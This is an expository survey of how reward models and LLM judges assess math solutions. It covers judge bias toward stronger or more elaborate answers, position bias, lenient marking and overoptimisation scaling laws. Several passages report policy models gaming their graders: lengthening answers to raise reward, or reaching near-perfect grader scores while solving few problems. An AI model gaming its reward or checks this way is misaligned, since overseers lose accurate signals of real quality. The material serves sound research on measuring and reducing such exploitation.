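A reward model that reads the problem carefully may still be unable to solve it. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied how a generative judge's ability to solve problems relates to its ability to judge solutions. They took eight language models' solutions to problems from GSM8K, AQUA-RAT (multiple-choice algebra) and MATH (competition problems), and formed all 36 pairings of the models, including each model with itself. They showed each pair of solutions to a judge in both orders, and the judge had to decide whether both were right, only the first, only the second, or neither.

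The table shows accuracy on pairs with exactly one right solution, in per cent. With four possible verdicts, guessing gives 25%.

| Judge | GSM8K | AQUA-RAT | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.2 | 66.4 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 76.9 | 69.2 | 79.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1 | 57.1 | 70.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27.8 | 24.1 | 22.6 |

Over all pairs, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 90% on GSM8K to 61% on MATH. Much of this fall probably comes from pairs in which both solutions were wrong, which are more common on hard problems. The judges were too ready to accept a solution, because they recognised two right solutions more than 95% of the time but had the most difficulty recognising two wrong ones. On pairs with one right solution, the table shows that the two Qwen judges did better on MATH than on GSM8K, so harder problems were not always harder to judge.

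Judges were sometimes close to 100% accurate when the more able model was right and the less able one wrong, but often below 20% when the reverse was true. The gap in ability between the two models accounted for over 78% of the variation in the judges' accuracy. Stephan and colleagues suggest that better models write more convincingly and in a recognisable style, which misleads the judges.

A judge that could recognise the better writer, and did nothing else, would produce this pattern and look good on average. Suppose one model solves 90% of problems and another 40%, independently. Exactly one of them is right on

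$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 58\%$$

of problems, and on 54% it is the better one. Always siding with the better model therefore gives the right verdict in 93% of these pairs, and the wrong verdict every time the weaker model is right. For a judge that can't check the work this is even a reasonable policy, much like deferring to a user who is usually right. It is useless for finding the cases in which a terse, unimpressive solution happens to be correct.

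The data are also consistent with an explanation that doesn't involve style. When a strong model gets a problem wrong and a weak one gets it right, the problem may have a feature that tends to mislead strong models. A strong judge would then be misled too, and would approve the wrong answer because it matches the judge's own.

To test the influence of style, Stephan and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the judges' verdicts from the two solutions. Some classifiers used only word counts, and others used only sequences of grammatical categories, such as a noun followed by a verb. They predicted about 70% to 75% of verdicts correctly, so verdicts are fairly predictable without any mathematics. The researchers take this as a sign that judges decide largely without regard to the reasoning, but the result doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Judges often return the same verdict,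 so a classifier that always predicted the most common one would already score well, and the 70% to 75% should be compared with that score. The features may also be related to correctness. A solution that breaks off early has different grammar from a complete one, and it is more often wrong.

The judges improved accuracy only slightly. Letting Llama 3.1 70B choose between two models' solutions raised accuracy by an average of 0.3 points over using the better of the two models alone. With Qwen 2.5 14B as the judge, the gain was 0.9 points. Having the judge solve the problem itself, then taking a majority vote over its answer and the two models' answers, generally worked better.

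These judges date from 2024, and current models can solve nearly all of GSM8K and MATH. The difficulty will have moved to harder problems, because judges agree with expert graders much less on questions they can't answer themselves. A judge that can solve 90% of a test's problems, and is right on 95% of those pairs and 50% of the rest, will still average over 90%, which hides its weakness on the problems it can't solve. A correct reference answer in the prompt helps most on those problems. The grading criteria for mathematics in *RM-OPD* (2026) instead require the judge to solve the problem itself before comparing the two answers.

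### Knowing the answer without using it

*Confidence as a Reward* offers further evidence that models that are better at solving math problems also tend to be better at judging solutions. Across eight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, scores on the MATH test had a correlation of 0.83 with accuracy on RewardMATH, where a model must pick the right solution out of ten.

The way the study measured judging for this correlation matters, because it didn't use verdicts from the models. It fed each solution through the model and recorded the average probability that the model gave to the words of the final answer:

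$$c = \pi(\text{final answer} \mid \text{problem}, \text{reasoning}).$$

The method picks the solution with the highest $c$. A model that is good at reaching right answers will tend to give them high probability, so some correlation between $c$ and correctness is almost inevitable. But $c$ can miss errors. In the tank example, "50" is nearly certain after "80 − 30 =", so $c$ would be high despite the false step. That the method works at all suggests that wrong reasoning often leaves the model somewhat uncertain of its final answer, but a low $c$ doesn't show where the error is.

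More telling is the comparison between ways of questioning one model. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct got these results on RewardMATH, where guessing gives 10%:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Score the solution out of 5 | 13.3% |
| Check each step, then answer yes or no | 16.6% |
| Probability of the final answer | 27.1% |
| New scoring layer, trained on right and wrong solutions | 6.8% |
| Probability of the final answer, after DPO on the same data | 36.0% |

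The first three rows use the same model, yet the result doubles depending on how its knowledge is read out. Part of the gap arises because a score out of 5 produces many ties. The fourth row is a reward model built the conventional way, and it did worse than guessing. This suggests that something went wrong in that training run, so the result is weak evidence about scoring models in general. *AceMath* trained such models on right and wrong solutions and got close to 70%. But the table does show that a reward model built on a capable solver can lose most of what the solver knew, so a model that can solve a problem may still be unable to judge solutions to it.

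### Full marks for a plausible attempt

If judges erred only because they couldn't solve the problems, they should do well when given the right answer. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four leading language models mark 224 answers that high-school students had written in real exams, with a reference solution and a marking scheme for each problem. Experts had marked the same answers.

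| Judge | Exact agreement with the expert | Two or more marks out |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% |

A second human marker marked a sample of 50 answers. The two markers gave the same mark on 82% of them and never differed by two or more marks, so the marking scheme was clear enough for people to apply.

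Mao and colleagues went through 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro had been at least two marks out. In 26 the dispute was over how much an error should cost, often because Gemini gave credit for work that followed from a mistake. In 20 the judge had been too lenient about a gap in the logic, and in 18 the student had skipped steps or set the work out unusually. They describe four cases in detail, each out of 14 marks:

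| Student's answer | Expert | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Simplifies a trigonometric function wrongly in the second line, then works with the wrong function | 2 | 11 |
| Gives a fragment of a derivation about a sequence and leaves the second part blank | 1 | 7 |
| Finds the right area of a triangle but omits much of the required working | 9 | 14 |
| Checks only the first few terms of a sequence and then gets a sum wrong | 5 | 10 |

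In the first and last of these, the judge found the mistake. Gemini's comments on the trigonometry called the wrong substitution a "Major Error" and noted that the later inequality was true only because the wrong function happened to have the same minimum as the right one. It still gave 11 marks. This matches the third row of the table for the tank example, where the judge identifies the false step and rewards the rest.

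Leniency makes a judge prefer wrong answers only when it is uneven. If Gemini had given every student five extra marks, the ranking would be unchanged. But its leniency varied across these four cases. Had they been answers to one problem, Gemini would have ranked the trigonometry answer, which deserved 2 marks, above the last answer, which deserved 5. The researchers chose these cases because the disagreements were large, and they compared no pairs, so the rate of such reversals is unknown.

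The student results also overstate the problem for reward models, which mostly score text from language models rather than exam scripts. Gemini 3 Pro matched the experts' marks exactly on 67.6% of 224 solutions that language models wrote to the same problems, and was two or more marks out on only 12.8%. Rewriting 72 badly marked student answers in a standard format left 89% of them at least two marks out, so neatness wasn't the reason for the gap. Asking Gemini to verify the work before marking it raised the share of large errors to 34.8%.

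### Where a habit of accepting steps comes from

Process reward models have a related weakness. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, list how often such models are right about correct steps and about wrong ones in PRMBench, a test of step-by-step judgement:

| Model | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM 7B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
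| ReasonEval 7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| ThinkPRM 7B | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 82.9% | 58.2% |
| GenPRM 7B | 52.3% | 73.9% |

If a false step like "a quarter of 120 is 30, so Ann then drains 30 litres" were typical of the test, Qwen-PRM would accept it about 69% of the time.

Agrawal and colleagues trace this preference to the training data. A wrong solution usually contains many correct steps before the first error. In PRM800K, a widely used collection of labelled steps, 73.1% of steps are correct, but only 14.2% of complete solutions are. A model that accepted every step would match nearly three quarters of the labels. Ordinary training scores each step separately, so when the model is unsure, accepting the step is more likely to match the label.

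To test this account, they instead trained a model on pairs, each with a correct and a wrong next step after the same opening, using the same kind of loss as a Bradley–Terry scoring model. The share of wrong steps accepted fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, which supports the account but still leaves nearly half undetected. The new training also included harder examples, so the drop may not be due to the new loss alone. Two other results in the table are hard to explain on this account. GenPRM errs in the opposite direction, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, still accepts about 42% of wrong steps.

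The account doesn't transfer directly to pairwise reward models, because every preference pair has exactly one chosen and one rejected answer, so there is no such imbalance. But the underlying fact that a wrong solution is mostly right may still apply. A solution with one false step in ten shares nine tenths of its content with a correct one, so the reward model has only a small difference to detect. Xie and colleagues showed that training corrects the model only weakly on such pairs.

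### Right answers with bad reasoning

Labels can also teach a reward model to credit plausible but invalid work. When a program labels solutions by their final answers, it marks a solution correct even if invalid steps led to the right answer, and a reward model trained on that solution learns to give high scores to those steps. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) documents such solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

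Correct answers reached by bad reasoning seem to be uncommon on standard problems. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare language models' solutions to MATH-500 problems with known solutions, and the answer and the reasoning very rarely disagreed. The researchers point out that a maths problem has so many possible answers that bad reasoning seldom produces the right one. Gemini may have missed some gaps, given how a later version marked the students, but the conclusion is plausible for problems that ask for a number. The same argument does not apply to problems that ask for a proof.

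Verdicts on pairs are much easier to get right by luck, because only two verdicts are possible. In the same study, judges often chose the better answer but gave a flawed critique on general preference pairs from HelpSteer3. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. Pairwise accuracy counts all of these as successes, so a judge that prefers the terse tank solution because the other one uses a numbered list scores the same as a judge that found the error in step 3.

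However, bad reasoning hidden behind a correct final answer can't explain most of the failures on RewardMATH or RM-Bench's maths pairs. The wrong solutions in those tests normally end in a wrong answer, so a judge that had the correct answer could reject them just by comparing final answers.

### Formal proofs and the order of presentation

In a formal language such as Lean, the theorem is given and the task is to derive it from the assumptions by valid steps, which a program then checks, so there is no final answer to compare. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) uses this check to build 250 pairs with unusually reliable labels. Each pair contains a proof that Lean accepts and a wrong one, with 50 pairs for each of five kinds of error. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the last column of the table shows how often it chose the correct proof both times. Random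 choice would do so 25% of the time.

| Judge | Correct proof first | Correct proof second | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 69.7% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.7% | 58.6% | 39.7% |
| Selene-1 70B, trained as a judge | 50.0% | 60.4% | 44.4% |
| RISE-Judge 7B, trained as a judge | 33.2% | 58.4% | 32.0% |
| Gödel-Prover-V2 32B | 37.2% | 34.4% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B | 94.9% | 9.8% | 9.4% |

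DeepSeek-Prover-V2 almost always chose whichever proof came first, so it scored very well when the correct proof was first and very badly when it was second. Neither score measures how well it judges proofs. Even Claude Opus 4.5 lost 15 points when the correct proof moved to second place. Because position bias mainly affects close pairs, swings this large suggest that the judges could barely distinguish the proofs in many of the pairs.

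The kinds of error give a better idea of what the judges were responding to. These are again the percentages right in both orders:

| Judge | One small change | Comments defending a wrong proof | Python instead of Lean | Typical prover mistakes | Long, elaborate wrong proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 | 52 | 72 | 50 | 60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 26 | 40 | 38 | 46 | 36 |
| Selene-1 70B | 44 | 44 | 96 | 18 | 20 |
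| CompassJudger 14B, trained as a judge | 28 | 34 | 100 | 12 | 2 |

CompassJudger rejected Python code every time, which requires only recognising the language. It chose the correct proof over a long, elaborate wrong one in both presentation orders for one pair out of 50. Authorship may partly explain this result, because a DeepSeek prover supplied the correct proofs and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the elaborate wrong ones, so the proofs differ in more than length and validity. Other pairs avoid this problem because Claude made one small change to a correct proof. On those pairs, GPT-5.2 and CompassJudger did about as well as random choice.

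The specialised provers, which write Lean proofs well, were among the worst judges. Ulusan and colleagues take this to mean that skill at proving theorems does not carry over to evaluating proofs, perhaps because the provers trained on correct proofs and never learned to find faults. The 0.83 correlation in *Confidence as a Reward* seems to conflict with this, but it comes from general-purpose models and is based on the probability of the final answer, not on verdicts.

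Some of the provers may also have failed at the format rather than the mathematics. The 8-billion-parameter Gödel-Prover-V2 was right on 10.8% of pairs when the correct proof came first and 4.8% when it came second. Always choosing the first proof would give 100% and 0%, and guessing would give about 50% in each order. To score so low in both orders by choosing wrong proofs, a judge would have to tell right from wrong proofs quite well and then reverse its verdicts. More likely, the prover often gave no usable verdict. This can't explain the results of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B, which gave a clear verdict in nearly every case, but one that depended on the order of the proofs.

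## What happens when models are selected or trained on these judgements

A reward model that overrates one kind of bad answer may still get most pairs right. But best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning both favour the answers it scores highest. If the overrated answers are among them, more selection or training eventually makes the results worse.

### How a small bias grows

Suppose that 50% of a policy model's answers to a question are correct and short, 30% are wrong and short, and 20% are wrong and long. The reward model ranks the long wrong answers first, the short correct ones second and the short wrong ones last. Best-of-N then returns a correct answer only if the sample contains no long answer and at least one correct one. The chance of no long answer is $0.8^N$, and the chance that every answer is short and wrong is $0.3^N$, so the probability of a correct result is

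$$0.8^N - 0.3^N.$$

When this reward model compares a correct answer with a wrong one, it prefers the correct one 60% of the time. The last column of the table shows a second reward model with the same pairwise accuracy but random errors. Its scores for correct and wrong answers follow two bell curves with the same spread, and the average is slightly higher for correct answers.

| N | Long wrong answers ranked first | Random errors |
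|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 55% | 55% |
| 4 | 40% | 59% |
| 16 | 3% | 65% |

The columns agree at N = 2 because best-of-2 is a single comparison, so pairwise accuracy determines the result. With larger samples, the result depends on which answers get the highest scores. If the errors are random, a very high score is still good evidence that an answer is correct. With the biased model, the highest scores go only to wrong answers. Taking the most common final answer would avoid this problem as long as the wrong answers don't all agree. This method beat eight reward models in the tests of PairJudge RM.

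Best-of-N uses only the ranking, but reinforcement learning also depends on the margins. Suppose the biased model scores short wrong answers 0, correct ones 1 and long wrong ones 1.2. The best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, as in the derivation of DPO. The share of correct answers is 59% at $\beta = 1$ and 60% at $\beta = 0.5$, then falls to 48% at 0.2 and 25% at 0.1. Weakening the penalty helps at first because short wrong answers become rare. After that, long wrong answers displace correct ones because they score 0.2 higher.

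### Curves that rise and then fall

*Overoptimisation* begins when raising the reward model's score further lowers the true quality of the answers. Measuring it takes so many judgements that collecting them from people would be too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as true quality. They used its labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, mostly on 90,000 comparisons each. They then optimised a policy model with 1.2 billion parameters against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

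They measured how far the policy model had moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy $\pi$ and the original $\pi_0$, and took its square root as the distance $d$:

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right], \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}.$$

This is the average of the log-ratio that the usual RLHF penalty contains. For best-of-N it has a simple form, $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which gives 0.2 at N = 2, 1.8 at N = 16 and 5.9 at N = 1,000. If the original policy's gold score counts as zero, these curves fit the results:

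$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty strength above). Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises and $\beta$ how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

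Under the first formula, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, reaching that point can take a very large N. If quality peaked at N = 100, the gain would vanish at around N = 5 million. Quality declines much more steeply in the invented example because one answer in five has the feature that the reward model overrates.

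Gao and colleagues also suggest why quality falls instead of levelling off. If the reward model's score were true quality plus independent bell-curve noise, part of the gain in score from selection would be noise, but true quality would keep rising, as in the last column of the table above. They expect the fall to come mainly from features that track quality in the training data but stop doing so in more extreme answers. Their example is length, because in other experiments they had seen optimised models write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

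Some of their other results are less intuitive:

- A policy model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.
- Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original policy than best-of-N for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.
- The penalty for drifting from the original model did not improve the gold score at any given distance. It acted like stopping the training early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

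The main weakness of the set-up is that it treats the gold model's score as the true quality of an answer. The experiment therefore measures how far a small reward model departs from a large one, but not any error the large one learned from its labels. If labellers approve persuasive wrong answers, as the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study did, real quality could peak before the gold score does.

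DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 judging quality.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better gold scores but could not find a clean rule for how much better. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

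$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}.$$

The reasoning assumes that the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve. The best of $N$ draws lies about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the average, and picking it produces a KL divergence $K$ of about $\log N$, so the gain grows with $\sqrt{K}$. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and give no information about any others, so even perfect use of the data can do no better than picking the best of $2M$ draws. Past that point, allowing a larger KL divergence brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation.

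To test this, the researchers took a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, and selected from up to 8,192 answers. They recorded the highest gold score each reward model reached at any N. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the square root is not well established for that model, but it fit significantly better for the larger reward models.

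Either way, the returns from adding comparisons diminish quickly. If the peak gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, increasing the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. The theory also assumes that any labelling errors are random, but the errors made by Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers were not.

### Tests built around overoptimisation

In their 2025 paper, Kim and colleagues looked for cheap tests that reveal how badly a reward model will overoptimise. They fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-N curve twice for each reward model, once to true quality ($f$) and once to the reward model's own score ($g$), and defined the degree of overoptimisation as the area between the curves relative to the area under the true one:

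$$\gamma = \frac{\int |f - g|}{\int f}.$$

A value of 0 means the score tracks quality perfectly. The study used 14 open reward models to choose among up to 1,024 solutions to each MATH-500 problem. Because the problems have known answers, the study could use correctness as the measure of true quality instead of a gold model.

Measuring $\gamma$ for one reward model requires scoring over 500,000 solutions, so the researchers tried 16 designs for a smaller test. The table shows how much of the variation in $\gamma$ some of these designs explained when a maths-tuned Mistral model wrote the solutions.

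| Right solutions | Wrong solutions | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| One by a person (as in RewardBench) | One by GPT-4 without RLHF | 3% |
| One by GPT-4o in three styles (as in RM-Bench) | One by GPT-4o in three styles | 41% |
| One by a person, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | 82% |
| One by a person, rewritten by GPT-4o (as in RewardMATH) | Nine from random models | 94% |
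| Three from random models | Three from random models | 89% |

RewardBench's design fails almost completely, as one would expect if reward models can pass by recognising who wrote each solution. Rewriting one wrong solution in different styles also works much worse than collecting wrong solutions from several models. A policy model makes many different mistakes during optimisation, and a test with only one mistake per problem can miss the kind that a reward model overrates.

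The degree of overoptimisation, $\gamma$, was in turn closely related to how well the reward models worked in use. For best-of-64 on MATH-500, this is nearly inevitable, since best-of-64 is one point on the curve that defines $\gamma$. The relationship with reinforcement learning results is better evidence, and $\gamma$ explained over 70% of the variation in them.

Kim and colleagues warn that the designs that tracked $\gamma$ most closely, explaining around 90% of its variation, explained 74% of the variation in reinforcement learning results, while another design explained 83%. They compare this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The comparison seems too strong, because nobody had trained a reward model to do well on these tests, and with at most 14 reward models the difference between 74% and 83% could be chance. They also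 offer a simpler explanation, that a strict test (the right solution must beat every wrong one) suits best-of-N, while reinforcement learning depends more on the average comparison.

### Whether benchmark scores predict results

Liu and colleagues checked RM-Bench against four policy models, each trained by reinforcement learning on a different reward model. RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the policies' results in maths, code and safety (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench (p = 0.51). Neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level. The p-values are consistent with a sample of 12 points (four reward models times three subjects), which is too few to tell the two correlations apart. The researchers used hard accuracy for maths and safety but normal accuracy for code. They give a reason for this, but the choice gave them more room to find a good fit.

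Kim and colleagues later tested nine reward models and found a strong negative correlation between a model's safety score on RM-Bench and the safety of the answers it selected. A language model judged the safety of those answers, which made the outcome unstable.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, reports the most direct test. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine leading reward models each labelled preference pairs from these answers, and the researchers used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each set of labels. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of the resulting models.

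| Reward model that labelled the pairs | Arena score of the trained model |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM 70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM 8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 1189 |
| None (original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest, did not improve the policy model. Among the nine, reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results. This pattern may not hold for reward models in general, because Frick and colleagues chose ones that already scored well on RewardBench, and a correlation within such a narrow range can easily differ from the one across all reward models. But a developer choosing among the top-scoring models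 is working within that same range, where RewardBench did not help identify the better ones.

Accuracy on human preference pairs predicted the Arena results best, and mathematics was the best predictor among the correctness tests. The new benchmark's overall correlation with the Arena results was 0.77. This figure is probably too high, since the researchers compared many combinations of metric and subject on only nine reward models, and the best of many noisy correlations will look stronger than it is. The Arena results also measure popularity with users, who may like the same formatting that reward models score highly. When the researchers adjusted the Arena scores for style, the human-preference tests predicted them slightly less well and the correctness tests predicted them just as well as before.

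RewardBench 2 reports much more data for its link to best-of-N performance, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues started from a Tulu model that averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tasks. DPO on the same preference data had raised a comparable model to 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that scored about 60.3.

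The exceptions were reward models built on a different model from the policy's, or trained on different prompts. Several of the highest scorers on the benchmark often failed to improve the policy at all, and changing the strength of the penalty did not help. This happened even with reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a close relative of the Tulu model. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of using the finished reward model.

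It is unclear why a mismatch matters so much. Unfamiliar writing alone does not seem to explain it, because the best-of-16 answers also came from the Tulu model, and reward models from other lineages were good at ranking those. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can move the policy further, towards answers that it would almost never have written before and that no benchmark of ordinary answers covers. Best-of-16 can only return an answer that the original policy wrote, and its KL divergence is only 1.8.

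### Why accuracy does not settle the outcome of training

Pairwise accuracy also doesn't account for how a policy model learns. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, treating ArmoRM's score as true quality. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in quality was below 0.4 for all four language models and sometimes negative. ArmoRM is a doubtful standard because it picked the right solution on only a fifth of RewardMATH's problems, but the researchers saw similar trends when they measured quality with another reward model and with a GPT judge.

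They explain the weak link with a simplified model of training. If the answers have nothing in common, the logit of answer $y$ (the quantity that sets its probability) changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. Three things follow:

- If a bad answer's score is wrong but still below average, the error does little harm, because training pushes the answer down anyway.
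- An error on an answer that the policy almost never writes has little effect.
- A common, mediocre answer can crowd out a rare, excellent one. Suppose the mediocre answer has a probability of 0.3 and scores 0.2 above average, while the excellent one has a probability of 0.01 and scores 1 above average. The rates are 0.06 and 0.01, so the mediocre answer's logit grows six times as fast.

In the last case, a reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer a low score would speed up learning, but pairwise accuracy would count that score as an error. Shang and colleagues tried a version of accuracy that ignores errors when all the rejected answers score below the policy's average. This version usually predicted results better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4.

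The same effect is a reason to worry about judges that give partial credit. In another experiment, Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When the model already met one constraint much more often than the other, giving half marks for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while a reward for meeting both let it learn both. When the two constraints started out about equally easy, both schemes tended to work. A lenient mathematics judge, like the one that gave 11 marks out of 14 to a solution worth 2, could similarly leave a policy model producing plausible attempts instead of correct solutions.

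*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives a policy's answers similar scores, however accurate the reward model is. How much the scores vary depends on which answers the policy writes, so the same reward model can work well for training one language model and poorly for another. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive link between reward model accuracy and policy performance, and reward models with similar accuracy produced policies that performed differently.

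Larger reward models seem harder to exploit during training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and used each in the same RLHF recipe. The policy trained with the smallest tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. With the largest, answer lengths were much more stable, and accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition was about 3% higher. Reward models with better RewardBench scores did not reliably produce better policies, and the paper found that susceptibility to shortcuts such as longer answers mattered more.

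In the worst cases, the reward is high or rising while true performance is poor. *Reward Under Attack* reports that a policy model trained against step-level graders of mathematics reached near-perfect scores while solving under 4% of the problems. *R-Align* (2026) compares two runs that trained Qwen3 8B with ordinary generative judges, Qwen3 14B and RRM 32B, which had comparable scores on three benchmarks. With Qwen3 14B as the judge, the policy model kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following. With RRM 32B, its average on those tests collapsed, even though the reward rose steadily in both runs.

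## Reducing the influence of surface features

A developer who finds that a reward model favours long or heavily formatted answers can change the preference pairs or the training loss and then retrain the model. The developer can instead change the finished scores or the network that computes them, which usually takes less compute because the model doesn't have to be trained again.

RM-Bench offers a way to judge methods for reducing the influence of style. The right answer has the more elaborate style in its easy pairs and the plainer style in its hard pairs. If a method removed the influence of style and changed nothing else, accuracy on easy and hard pairs would move to about the level of accuracy on normal pairs. If hard accuracy ends up above easy accuracy, the model has started to favour plain answers. Normal accuracy should rise only if the model gets better at telling right from wrong.

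### Changing the preference pairs

Discarding pairs until length no longer predicts the label can remove much of the data. When Singhal and colleagues balanced WebGPT this way, their reward model's accuracy fell almost to chance. Developers can add pairs instead. As a baseline for their own method, Liu and colleagues had answers rewritten to be longer, plainer or more confident, built new pairs from the rewrites, and continued training five finished reward models on a mix of old and new pairs. Average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose only from 52.5% to 54.5%. A recipe adapted from RRM, an earlier method that builds extra pairs from the existing data, reached 56.8%.

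Another option is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in a surface feature. In the two-feature example, a tie between a long and a short answer pulls the length weight $w_l$ towards zero without changing the correctness weight. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a proof by Moya and colleagues that this works for a simple class of models. Pairs that really are tied are hard to produce.

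Wang and colleagues keep the existing pairs and change how much each one counts:

1. They train a scoring model as usual.
2. They sample many slightly different versions of its weights, all of which still fit the training data well.
3. For each training pair, they measure how its loss varies across these versions together with the loss on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard pairs. With its sign reversed, this covariance is the pair's *susceptibility*. It estimates how each of the three losses would change if the pair counted for more.
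4. They choose a target, here a higher loss on easy pairs and a lower one on the others, and solve for the weights that should produce it.
5. They train a new model with those weights.

The weight of pair $j$ is

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^{+} d\mu)_j,$$

where $\chi^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the table of susceptibilities, $d\mu$ is the target and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If a weight comes out negative, as it did for 5.3% of the 74,508 pairs, the chosen and rejected answers swap places.

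With Gemma 2 9B as the base model, hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and easy accuracy fell by 14.0. Easy accuracy fell by 44 points on safety prompts that a model ought to answer. The researchers traced most of this to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. The method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, which removed much of the evidence that needless refusals are bad. Restoring their weights to 1 reduced the fall to 13 points without reducing the gain on hard pairs. Setting a separate target for each subject also avoided the large fall, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 then fell by 4.3 points instead of 1.4.

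Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours. The resulting weights also raised hard accuracy by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points for Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The team used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing its settings, so neither benchmark is an independent test.

### Splitting the score during training

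*ODIN* (2024) gives the reward model two outputs, a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$. The Bradley–Terry loss applies to their sum, so together they must explain the labels. A second term pushes the length signal into one of them:

$$\big|\text{corr}(r^Q, \ell)\big| - \text{corr}(r^L, \ell),$$

where $\ell$ is the number of tokens in the answer and the correlations run over a training batch. A third term keeps the two sets of output weights at right angles. After training, the developer throws the length score away and uses only $r^Q$.

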